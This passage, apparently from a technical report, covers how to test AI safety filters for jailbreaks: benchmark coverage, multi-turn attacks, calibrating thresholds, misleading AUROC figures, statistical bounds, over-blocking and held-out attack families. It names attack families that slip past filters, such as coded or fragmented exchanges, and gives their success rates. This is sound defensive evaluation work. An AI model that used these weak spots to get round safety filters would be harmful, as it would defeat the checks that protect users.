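The three benchmarks cover 4 of the 24 cells and partly cover 2 more, or 25% at most. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells. None of the six covers any cell in the service-disruption row or the model-internals column.

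Iyer and colleagues say the three main benchmarks share no cells in the grid, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. One of those cells contains no attack types, so the list of attacks omits something that two benchmarks already test. Sorting attacks into cells is also partly a matter of judgement. A second language model re-sorted 200 of them and chose the same cell 80.5% of the time. The headline figure is more reliable than this suggests, because the researchers assigned the benchmarks to cells by hand.

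The 25% figure is misleading for a filter that judges harmful text, because the harmful-output row is the most relevant and HarmBench covers four of its six cells, two of them only partly. One of the remaining cells has no published attacks in the collection. The other involves model internals, which someone who can only send text to a service usually can't manipulate. The disruption row is still partly relevant because it includes attacks that make a filter block harmless requests.

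In the harmful-output row, the problem is instead that a cell can count as covered while most of its attacks remain untested. Iyer and colleagues count a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods for it or a dedicated set of tests. HarmBench has five methods based on persuasion or deception, but the list has 108 types of attack in that cell. Even excluding types that no paper has described, dozens are probably untested.

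HarmBench's coverage depends on what one counts. It touches 67% of the cells in the harmful-output row, and those cells contain 97% of the row's attack types. But HarmBench has only 18 attack methods, so it can directly test only about 5% of the types. A filter might also handle many of the untested types if they resemble the tested ones, but that needs evidence. Anyone reporting coverage should give both the number of cells touched and the number of distinct attacks in each.

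### Single messages and conversations

HarmBench-style prompts are usually a single message, as are all the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark. A good score on single messages may be weak evidence of how well a filter handles conversations.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six openly available models in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026). They sent each model 100 single-message jailbreaks with no added defence. They also held 1,000 conversations with each model, spreading a harmful request over four turns while a monitor checked for attacks.

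| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded | Four-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of the six models. The best evidence is that four of the models refused every single-message attack, yet one of those four failed in 5% of multi-turn conversations and another in 76%.

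The conclusion is too strong as a general claim, though. The two models that did worst on single messages had the second- and third-highest failure rates in conversations. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Six models are too few to tell whether the true correlation is weak or strong. The two tests also used different prompts, and only the conversations had a monitor, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. Neither test included a filter that blocks harmful answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about such filters.

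*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a fairly strong rank correlation (0.73) between models' single-turn and multi-turn safety scores, but one model ranked third on single turns and eighth on conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful goals in single messages and conversations, which removes one of the differences in the test by Pratap and colleagues. The conversations still exposed more failures.

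Single-turn scores can be informative about conversations, but they don't replace multi-turn tests. The grid should include the number of turns as a dimension. Otherwise testers may use several turns only for gradual escalation, although a false framing or a code can also build up during a conversation.

### Kinds of attack missing from the list

A full grid covers only the kinds of attack someone thought to list, and the list keeps growing. Iyer and colleagues collected mentions of attacks in papers, and about 20% of the mentions from the first half of 2026 were of attacks that the paper presented as new. The true share of new attacks may be higher or lower, since the language model sometimes missed obscure attacks and some papers may have renamed old ones.

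Testers can estimate how much a test set is missing by sorting the successful attacks they have collected into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of successful attacks collected. For example, if testers collect 200 successful attacks on a filter and 14 kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

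This works because an attack that is the only one of its kind in the collection would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. That is true of 14 of the 200 attacks, or 7%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same method for software, where testers look for new kinds of program behaviour much as ecologists look for new species.

An estimate from only 200 attacks can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any mix of attack types, provided the samples are independent. For 200 attacks, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the true value. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most five points would take more than 10,000 attacks.

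The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It is zero if the testers sort their 200 attacks into seven broad families and see each family many times, but 100% if every difference in wording makes a new kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities into 78 categories by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the estimated share of use with too little data. Testers should therefore settle their categories before counting. A sensible rule is to separate two attacks if a filter could plausibly catch one and miss the other for a different reason.

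A deeper problem is that the Good–Turing estimate assumes each attack is an independent draw from the same population, but attackers adapt and copy what works. Suppose the testers in the example find a reliable method and submit 200 more attacks of kinds they have already seen several times. The estimate falls from 7% (14/200) to 3.5% (14/400), although nobody has looked for anything new. When someone then has a new idea, several new kinds of attack may appear at once. *STADS* (2018) warns of such surges in software testing when a program uses earlier results to choose its next inputs. Repairing the filter also breaks the assumption, because attackers switch to methods that still work.

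Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied programs that test software in this adaptive way. They found that standard estimates substantially understated the chance of finding something new. Someone who trusted those estimates might stop testing too early, because reaching the intended level of risk would take orders of magnitude longer.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high, as Lee and Böhme (2026) found in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* when the things being counted tended to appear together. A tester using it would have spent seven times longer than with their improved method. The same could happen with jailbreaks if one new attack combines a new cipher with a new story and testers count it as two discoveries. So testers can't correct the 7% just by rounding it up.

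Testers can bring the assumption closer to the truth by recruiting many attackers who work separately and counting only each person's first success. Each attacker still adapts to the filter, but none copies the others. The estimate then describes what another attacker with similar skills, time and access would be likely to find. It doesn't apply to a specialist with better tools. Even if the 7% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how often an unseen attack will work once somebody has found it.

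## Setting the threshold and reading the results

A filter gives every test case a score, but its miss rate and false-alarm rate can't be calculated until someone chooses a threshold. Operators usually start by deciding what false-alarm rate (the share of harmless exchanges blocked) they can tolerate, and use harmless text alone to find the threshold that meets it. Testers then run the harmful cases at that threshold to see how many the filter catches.

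### From a budget to a threshold

Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless exchanges, and has 1,000 harmless exchanges that were not used to train the filter. The operator scores them all with the filter and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The limit allows ten false alarms, so the operator sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, and the filter blocks anything that scores higher.

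In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, slightly simplified, the threshold is

*τ<sub>α</sub>* = *Q*<sub>1−*α*</sub>({*s*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *C*})

Here *α* is the budget, *C* is the set of harmless exchanges, *s*(*x*) is the filter's score for exchange *x*, and *Q*<sub>1−*α*</sub> is the quantile that leaves a share *α* of the scores above it. If one high score can stop a streamed answer, *s*(*x*) is the highest score at any point in the answer.

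A system with separate input and output filters has two thresholds, which the operator must set together. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Compared with the model alone, the filters could block at most an extra 0.5% of multi-turn WildChat queries and an extra 5% of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The whole system could block at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries.

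Setting a threshold for a strict false-alarm budget takes many harmless exchanges. With 1,000 exchanges, a 0.1% budget allows only one false alarm, so the second-highest score sets the threshold. By chance alone, the true rate of false alarms could then easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.56%. With 10,000 exchanges the range is about 0.05% to 0.18%, and with 100,000 it is about 0.08% to 0.12%.

Real traffic also contains some harmful exchanges. If 10 of 10,000 supposedly harmless exchanges are in fact harmful and score near the top, they use up the whole 0.1% allowance. The threshold ends up too high and the filter misses more attacks. Reading the 50 or 100 highest-scoring exchanges should be enough to prevent this, because only the highest scores affect where the threshold falls.

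### Curated prompts and real users

The harmless text also has to resemble what the filter will read in use. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch in their November 2026 test of four detectors that use a model's internal signals, covering four open chat models and twelve attack families. One detector, MTK, checks whether the stored prompts most similar to a new prompt are harmless or harmful. The other three use gradients, signs of refusal inside the model, and a simple trained probe, respectively. The researchers also included a crude baseline that flags improbable-looking text.

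Each threshold was first set for 5% false alarms using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

A threshold based on 200 prompts will be somewhat off by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, which gave fewer false alarms. The problem was therefore the kind of text rather than the sample size, because the Dolly prompts scored lower than the real ones and put the threshold too low.

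Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to around 5%, but detection fell. On one model, Vicuna, the trained probe caught an average of 76.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 40.3% with the corrected one. Quoting 76.5% detection at 5% false alarms would be misleading, because no single threshold gives both on real traffic.

Thresholds can also turn out higher than they need to be. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but their four systems refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. This kind of error doesn't inconvenience users, but the operator could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks while staying within the same limit on false alarms.

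A threshold that transfers poorly to new data can increase both false alarms and missed detections. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. Its calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies (8%) from the first model and 69 of 192 (36%) from the second. If the new replies had been like the old ones, a false-alarm rate above about 1.5% would have been unlikely. For the first model, raising the threshold to the calibrated level had also cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

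### Thresholds go out of date

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

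The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. An update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change how harmful and harmless prompts rank, but it puts more harmless prompts above a fixed threshold.

The operator can fix this fairly easily by keeping the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, scoring them again after the update and recalculating the threshold. This returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. The stored prompts need protection, though. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt store with high-scoring harmful prompts, the recalculated threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The ten planted prompts had used up the allowance of ten false alarms, which raised the threshold to the level of their scores.

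These probes read the generator's internal signals, so updating the generator changes their input directly. A separate filter that reads only text will give the same text the same score after the update. But the updated generator may write longer or more technical answers, so the operator of a text filter should recheck the false-alarm rate too.

### A high AUROC with almost no detection

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It summarises performance across all thresholds, but the operator uses only one, and a filter with a high AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold.

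Take an invented test with 100 harmless prompts and 20 attacks:

| Prompts | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 92 | 0.40 or lower |
| Odd but harmless prompts | 8 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and so on up to 0.78 |
| Attacks | 20 | 0.60 each |

There are 20 × 100 = 2,000 ways to pair an attack with a harmless prompt. The attack scores higher in 20 × 92 = 1,840 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92, which sounds good.

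With a 5% false-positive budget, five harmless prompts may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the sixth-highest harmless score, 0.73. All 20 attacks score 0.60, so the filter detects none of them. With an 8% budget, the threshold drops to 0.40 or lower, and the filter detects all 20.

A high AUROC guarantees less about detection as the allowed false-positive rate gets lower. For example, if every attack scores just below the top 1% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.99, but the filter catches no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

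Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in real detectors. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that add a machine-optimised string to the request, but at a 5% budget it caught 0.2% of them, or one prompt in 500. Those prompts all contained the same underlying request, so the researchers built 850 more with different requests, and MTK caught 0.7% of those. When they removed the strings, it caught 96.9%.

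On Llama 2, detection of the original attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in setting the threshold can therefore mean that the filter catches only a small share of these attacks instead of all of them. Testers should report detection at false-alarm rates slightly above and below the one they intend to use.

At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4%. Ranking methods by AUROC could also put them in the wrong order. On Llama 2, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the crude baseline (0.935 versus 0.574) but caught fewer attacks at a 1% budget (12.5% versus 17.1%).

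These were research detectors on small, fairly old models, and each 1% threshold depended on about ten harmless prompts, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial filters. But AUROC can mislead in the same way for any filter that produces a score, and a company that allows only 0.1% of harmless prompts to be flagged needs a much stricter threshold than any of these tests used.

### What zero misses can support

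Suppose a filter catches every case in an attack family. Its true miss rate might still be well above zero, because the test might not have included the cases it misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

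*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The shortcut 3/*n* works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Each family's bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If someone tests twelve independent families and claims that none has a miss rate above its bound, the chance that the claim is wrong can reach 46%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% equally among the families by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/12.

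| Cases per family, with no misses | Upper bound for one family | Upper bound for all twelve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| 180 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |

Pooling the cases makes the filter look much better. Zero misses in 360 cases, 30 from each of 12 families, puts the average miss rate below 0.8%, but the same results allow a miss rate of up to 16.7% in the worst family. With 30 cases in each of the 336 cells of the previous section's grid, the bound for the worst cell is about 25%.

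A result with a few misses can still be useful. One miss raises the single-family bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, with no near-duplicates, and that the testers would notice if the filter missed an attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report of none. The same question applies to an automated grader that decides whether a harmful answer got through. If the grader recognises only half of such answers, zero recorded failures in 180 cases supports an upper bound of about 3.3% on the failure rate, instead of 1.7%.

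### Ranking very good filters

Random samples are of little use for choosing between two filters that both miss very little. Suppose the first misses 0.1% of harmful cases and the second misses 0.05%. In separate random samples of 3,000 harmful cases, the first would miss 3 on average and the second 1.5. The worse filter would match or beat the better one about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need roughly 47,000 harmful cases for each filter, far more than they could realistically find by sampling live traffic.

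Small counts of successful attacks by people have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against their oldest system and one in 198,000 against their newest, so the newest system's rate was just over a quarter of the oldest's. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable and each query were an independent try, the newest would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence of improvement.

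Testers comparing two filters can learn more from harder cases. If both filters miss a substantial share of a difficult set, a few hundred cases may be enough to show which one misses fewer. The result applies to difficult cases of that kind, and testers shouldn't present it as a miss rate for ordinary harmful requests.

### What over-blocking costs

The filters that held up in Anthropic's first contest refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, so no ordinary service could have used them. Sharma and colleagues later built a version for the same kinds of weapons that refused about 1.74%. It did better on a sample of stored attacks from the contest, but the contestants hadn't designed those attacks to beat it.

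Two other figures from Anthropic are easy to misread as measurements of the same thing:

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Extra refusals compared with the model alone | All refusals by the filter |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | One month of traffic |
| Harms covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

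The first figure amounts to about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The second comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored live traffic without blocking anything. Neither study removed correct refusals from its count. The two figures also use different units, which matters because blocks add up over a conversation.

Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes both figures as refusal rates on harmless queries and reports an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison. They remeasured a system of the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop to 0.050% about a third. Two intermediate systems refused less than either, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

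An average over all traffic can also hide how heavily filters affect one group of users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this affected under 5% of sessions, but the share could be close to 100% for a biology student.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gives some idea of how unevenly the filter blocked harmless questions. It used 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. By the formula for zero events, those 45 questions show only that the rate across those three subjects was probably below about 6.4%. The biology result is much clearer, since 15 blocks out of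 15 would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 80%.

How badly a block affects users also depends on what happens next. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside evaluators handled Fable 5's refusals. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the system scored 93.18% when the weaker model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The same change lowered the evaluator's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who looked only at the index would have concluded that refusals hardly mattered.

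A single block can do more damage in a longer task, because it may spoil work already under way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the filters and stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

Anthropic had expected many of these false alarms. It deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable case for a temporary broad filter, especially since users still got an answer from a weaker model in Anthropic's own apps. It is less persuasive for people who work mostly in biology, because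 they benefited little from the early release.

In August the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The filter still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, by design. These blocks follow from the policy, so an operator should count them separately from false alarms, even though they also prevent virologists from using the model for their work.

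### A results table

The tables below show how testers might report results for a hypothetical exchange filter on a general-purpose chatbot. The testers set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 0.1% of 20,000 harmless exchanges from recent traffic, then ran the filter on 300 harmful cases from each of seven attack families.

| Attack family | Missed, out of 300 | Detection rate | 95% interval |
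|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist vocabulary | 9 | 97.0% | 93.1–98.7% |
| False framing | 6 | 98.0% | 94.4–99.3% |
| Encodings | 24 | 92.0% | 86.7–95.3% |
| Machine-optimised strings | 3 | 99.0% | 95.9–99.8% |
| Gradual escalation | 15 | 95.0% | 90.4–97.4% |
| **Fragmented or coded exchanges (worst family)** | **66** | **78.0%** | **70.9–83.7%** |
| Text addressed to the filter | 3 | 99.0% | 95.9–99.8% |
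| Average | 18 | 94.0% | |

The intervals hold for all seven families at once with 95% confidence. They account for random variation in which cases entered the test, but not for errors in the labels or the threshold.

The false-alarm results come from fresh harmless exchanges, because the ones that set the threshold would meet the budget automatically.

| Harmless traffic | Exchanges | Blocked | False-alarm rate | 95% interval |
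|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent everyday traffic | 20,000 | 22 | 0.11% | 0.07–0.17% |
| School chemistry questions | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Long documents | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.7–2.1% |
| Harmless requests in attack disguises | 2,100 | 189 | 9.0% | 7.8–10.3% |

The testers should report the threshold along with the tables, as well as the source and date of the harmless text used to set it and the versions of the filter and generator. Without these, readers can't tell whether a later change in the results comes from the filter, the traffic or an update.

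On these results, the filter meets its false-alarm budget on everyday traffic, but 16% to 29% of attacks in the worst family could be getting through. The operator can't fix that just by lowering the threshold, because everyday false alarms are already at the limit. Based on the chemistry row, a tutoring company that adopted the filter with the same threshold could expect to block about 1.5% of its students' chemistry questions, 15 times the original budget.

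## Testing on attacks the filter has not seen

A detection rate measures how well a filter catches attacks like the ones in the test. If the developers trained the filter on those attacks or similar ones, the rate may be much higher than it would be against new kinds of attack. Testers can estimate the difference by keeping whole families of attacks out of the filter's development and using them only in the final test.

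### How familiarity raises a score

The simplest problem is leakage, where test cases end up in the filter's training data. Most filters start from a general language model trained on a large share of the public internet, so leakage can happen even when the filter's developers are careful. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's benchmark report, warns that well-known public collections of prompt-injection attacks almost certainly appear in the training data of any modern detector built on such a model, including the vendor's own.

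A filter can also learn an attack's style without having seen the test cases. If every role-play jailbreak in the training data opens with a similar announcement, the filter can score well by recognising the announcement, and a role-play jailbreak that opens differently may get through. Deleting duplicates from the test set removes leaked cases but doesn't stop the filter from relying on style.

The effect of leakage on a published score is hard to measure. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a small filter, describes an audit that found leaked cases in one category of a large attack collection. The filter caught 99.6% of that category. Removing the whole category lowered the filter's overall detection rate from 80.6% to 78.4%, but the category made up only about a tenth of the collection, and its cases may have been easy to detect even without leakage.

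*GuardNet* (2026) reports a far bigger contrast. One public detector had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper calls this evidence of memorisation. But the detector is meant to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, and those JailbreakBench prompts are undisguised requests, so it might have missed them even if it had not memorised any data.

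### Holding out a whole family

A held-out-family test goes as follows:

1. Sort the attacks into families and set one family aside, along with any near-copies elsewhere in the data.
2. Train the filter on the other families and on harmless text.
3. Set the threshold, and choose between versions of the filter, without using the held-out family.
4. Run the filter on the held-out family and on harmless requests in the same disguise, and record both error rates.
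5. Put the family back, set aside the next one, and train again from the start.

With seven attack families, this means training seven filters, each without one family, plus an eighth on all seven. Suppose the eighth misses 8% of new encoded requests, but the filter trained without encodings misses 45%. The 8% is a fair estimate of the miss rate for encodings like those in the training data, but the 45% is a better guide to what might happen with an unfamiliar type of attack. Testers who can't retrain a commercial filter can still leave a family out when they set its threshold, or write new attacks.

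Results from one attack family can mislead, so it is worth repeating the test for every family. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared several defences under two automated attacks. Under a genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts, a guard model let through 3% of attempts and a prompt that encourages the generator to refuse let through 75%. When a language model wrote the attacks, the guard let through 19% and the refusal prompt 7%. The attacks had very different budgets (a median of 720 candidates per request for the genetic search and 24 for the language model), so their results aren't directly comparable, but which of these two defences looked better still depended on the attack used.

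Detectors can also do very well on kinds of attack they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. It held out each of four attack families in turn and trained the detector on the other three. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms. All four families are attempts to extract the hidden instructions, which probably makes an unseen family easier to recognise. Harmful requests cover many topics, so recognising unseen attacks is unlikely to be as easy for a safety filter.

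### Why a random split is too easy

A common shortcut is to set aside a random fifth of all the attacks for testing. Suppose a family contains 500 prompts, with each of 100 harmful requests placed in five role-play stories. After the split, each story appears about 80 times in the training data. The chance that a test prompt's request appears nowhere in training is about 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%, because all four of its other versions would have to land in the test set too. The test therefore measures how well the filter recognises requests and stories that were already in its training data.

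Published attack collections can be even more repetitive than this. The original machine-optimised attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues tested all contain the same request, so any random split would put that request on both sides.

Data for filters that read answers may include many different answers to the same question. Jeon and colleagues sent each of their questions to up to 16 generators, often with several attack techniques. If the answers were split at random between training and test sets, a classifier could learn which questions tend to get harmful answers and then recognise those questions in the test. They therefore kept all the answers to a question in the same set, and ran the final test on two benchmarks that were absent from training.

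This is a good test of new questions but not of new attack families, because the same four techniques produced both the training answers and the final test answers. On answers to requests split into parts, the smaller of the two main classifiers missed 50.6% of harmful cases and the larger missed 11.6%. These are miss rates for a kind of attack the classifiers had seen in training, and there are also doubts about the study's labels.

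### Ten filters on public and new prompts

The best-known evidence of a gap between familiar and new attacks comes from Young, whose November 2025 test of ten public filters used 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. All the filters did worse on the new prompts, but by very different amounts:

| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop, in points |
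|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young suggests that the filters with large drops overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because of leakage, but accepts that the results can't prove leakage.

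Part of the drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A filter that never blocked anything would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 31-point drop unrelated to familiarity with the prompts.

Even allowing for this, Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new prompts. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Chance isn't a good explanation for the gap either. The sample of 145 new prompts is small, but Young puts its margin of error at about 8 points either way.

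Difficulty is a more serious problem. Most of the new prompts presented requests as research or business, and Young wrote them expecting such framings to work. Public prompts also varied in difficulty. Across all ten filters, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories but 57% on real jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, so being public doesn't by itself make a prompt easy.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's examples of attacks that filters miss include a new prompt asking what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the filters' makers might have disagreed with them.

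Finally, the test used only inputs, so it can't show whether filters that read answers have a similar gap.

Small drops need to be interpreted as carefully as large ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half the harmful prompts in both groups. It explicitly passed only 12.5% of harmful prompts overall, so for roughly 38% it seems to have given no verdict that the software could read. A filter that flipped a coin would have no drop, yet Young treats a small drop as a sign that a filter generalises well, and recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise. It is better to compare filters by how many unseen attacks they catch at the same false-alarm rate.

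### Isolating the effect of familiarity

To isolate the effect of leakage, testers must vary only whether the filter has seen the test cases. The cleanest way is to train two copies of a filter on the same data, add the public test cases to one copy's training data, and then run both copies on those cases.

If retraining isn't possible, testers can write new requests that match the public ones in topic, difficulty, labelling rules and share of harmless cases, and present both sets plainly and in the same professional framings. If leakage explains the gap, the filter will do better on the old requests, framed or not. If framing explains it, the filter will do worse on framed requests, old or new. Young's comparison changed both the requests and their framing, so it can't separate the two explanations.

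Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, come close to the retraining design. They trained the same kind of prompt filter separately on three collections and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores:

| Training collection | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
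| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On every test, the version trained on the collection the test came from did best, by 5 to 16 points. This shows that familiarity with a source can help even when no test cases have leaked into the training data. Some of the advantage probably comes from learning each collection's labelling rules, and the collections also differ in other ways, such as which harms they contain. An effect of this size wouldn't explain most of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, although memorising the exact test cases could add to it.

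### When the disguise gives the attack away

Choi and colleagues found that disguising a harmful request sometimes makes it easier to catch. They used four automated jailbreak methods to disguise 480 specialist prompts from finance, medicine and law. Some filters, including Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, caught more of the requests after some of these disguises than before.

They hypothesise that these filters detected the structure the jailbreak added, which they call the attack's "form", rather than the harm in the technical request. The team that built the injury filter suspected something similar about its own gains.

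The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Some jailbreak methods rewrite the request, and the new wording may spell out harm that the jargon had hidden. Testers could check this by applying the same jailbreak methods to harmless specialist requests. If the filter blocks those just as often, it is reacting to the jailbreak method rather than to the harm.

A filter that blocks anything odd-looking can do very well on an unseen family of odd-looking attacks, such as ciphers or strange strings, but may still fail on a new attack written in ordinary prose. Testers should therefore hold out at least one family that looks like normal conversation, as well as the odd-looking ones.

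Choi and colleagues also retrained their own filter on 270 disguised specialist prompts, all made with just one of the four methods. The new version beat the other filters on disguised specialist requests. Because it had trained on one method, only its results on the other three can show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

### Thresholds that fit only known attacks

Sometimes a filter scores an unseen attack higher than harmless text, but the threshold does not separate the two. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that scores each prompt for harm from 0 to 1. At the normal threshold of 0.25, it caught all 60 prompts with noisy strings added and all 100 encoded prompts, but none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure.

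| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught | Other harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (normal) | 0% | 95.9% |
| 0.07 | 0% | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 97.6% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 98.7% |

The paper's figures for false alarms conflict. None of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, so the lower threshold of 0.03 would flag none of them. But the filter's reported precision at the normal threshold implies about 120 false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, or 6%. If that is right, the false-alarm rate at 0.03 must be at least 6%, since lowering a threshold can't remove false alarms.

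The harmless prompts also came from the same collection as the harmless training data. They may have included few harmless requests with the research or teaching framings that Ahmed and colleagues associate with DrAttack, and those are the requests a lower threshold is most likely to block.

The 100% isn't a result on an unseen family either, because Ahmed and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at the scores of the same 60 attacks. A fair test would set the threshold before looking at the attack scores. If they had set it using only harmless text, allowing a 1% false-alarm rate, it would have been about 0.009 based on their reported scores, and the filter would still have caught all 60 attacks.

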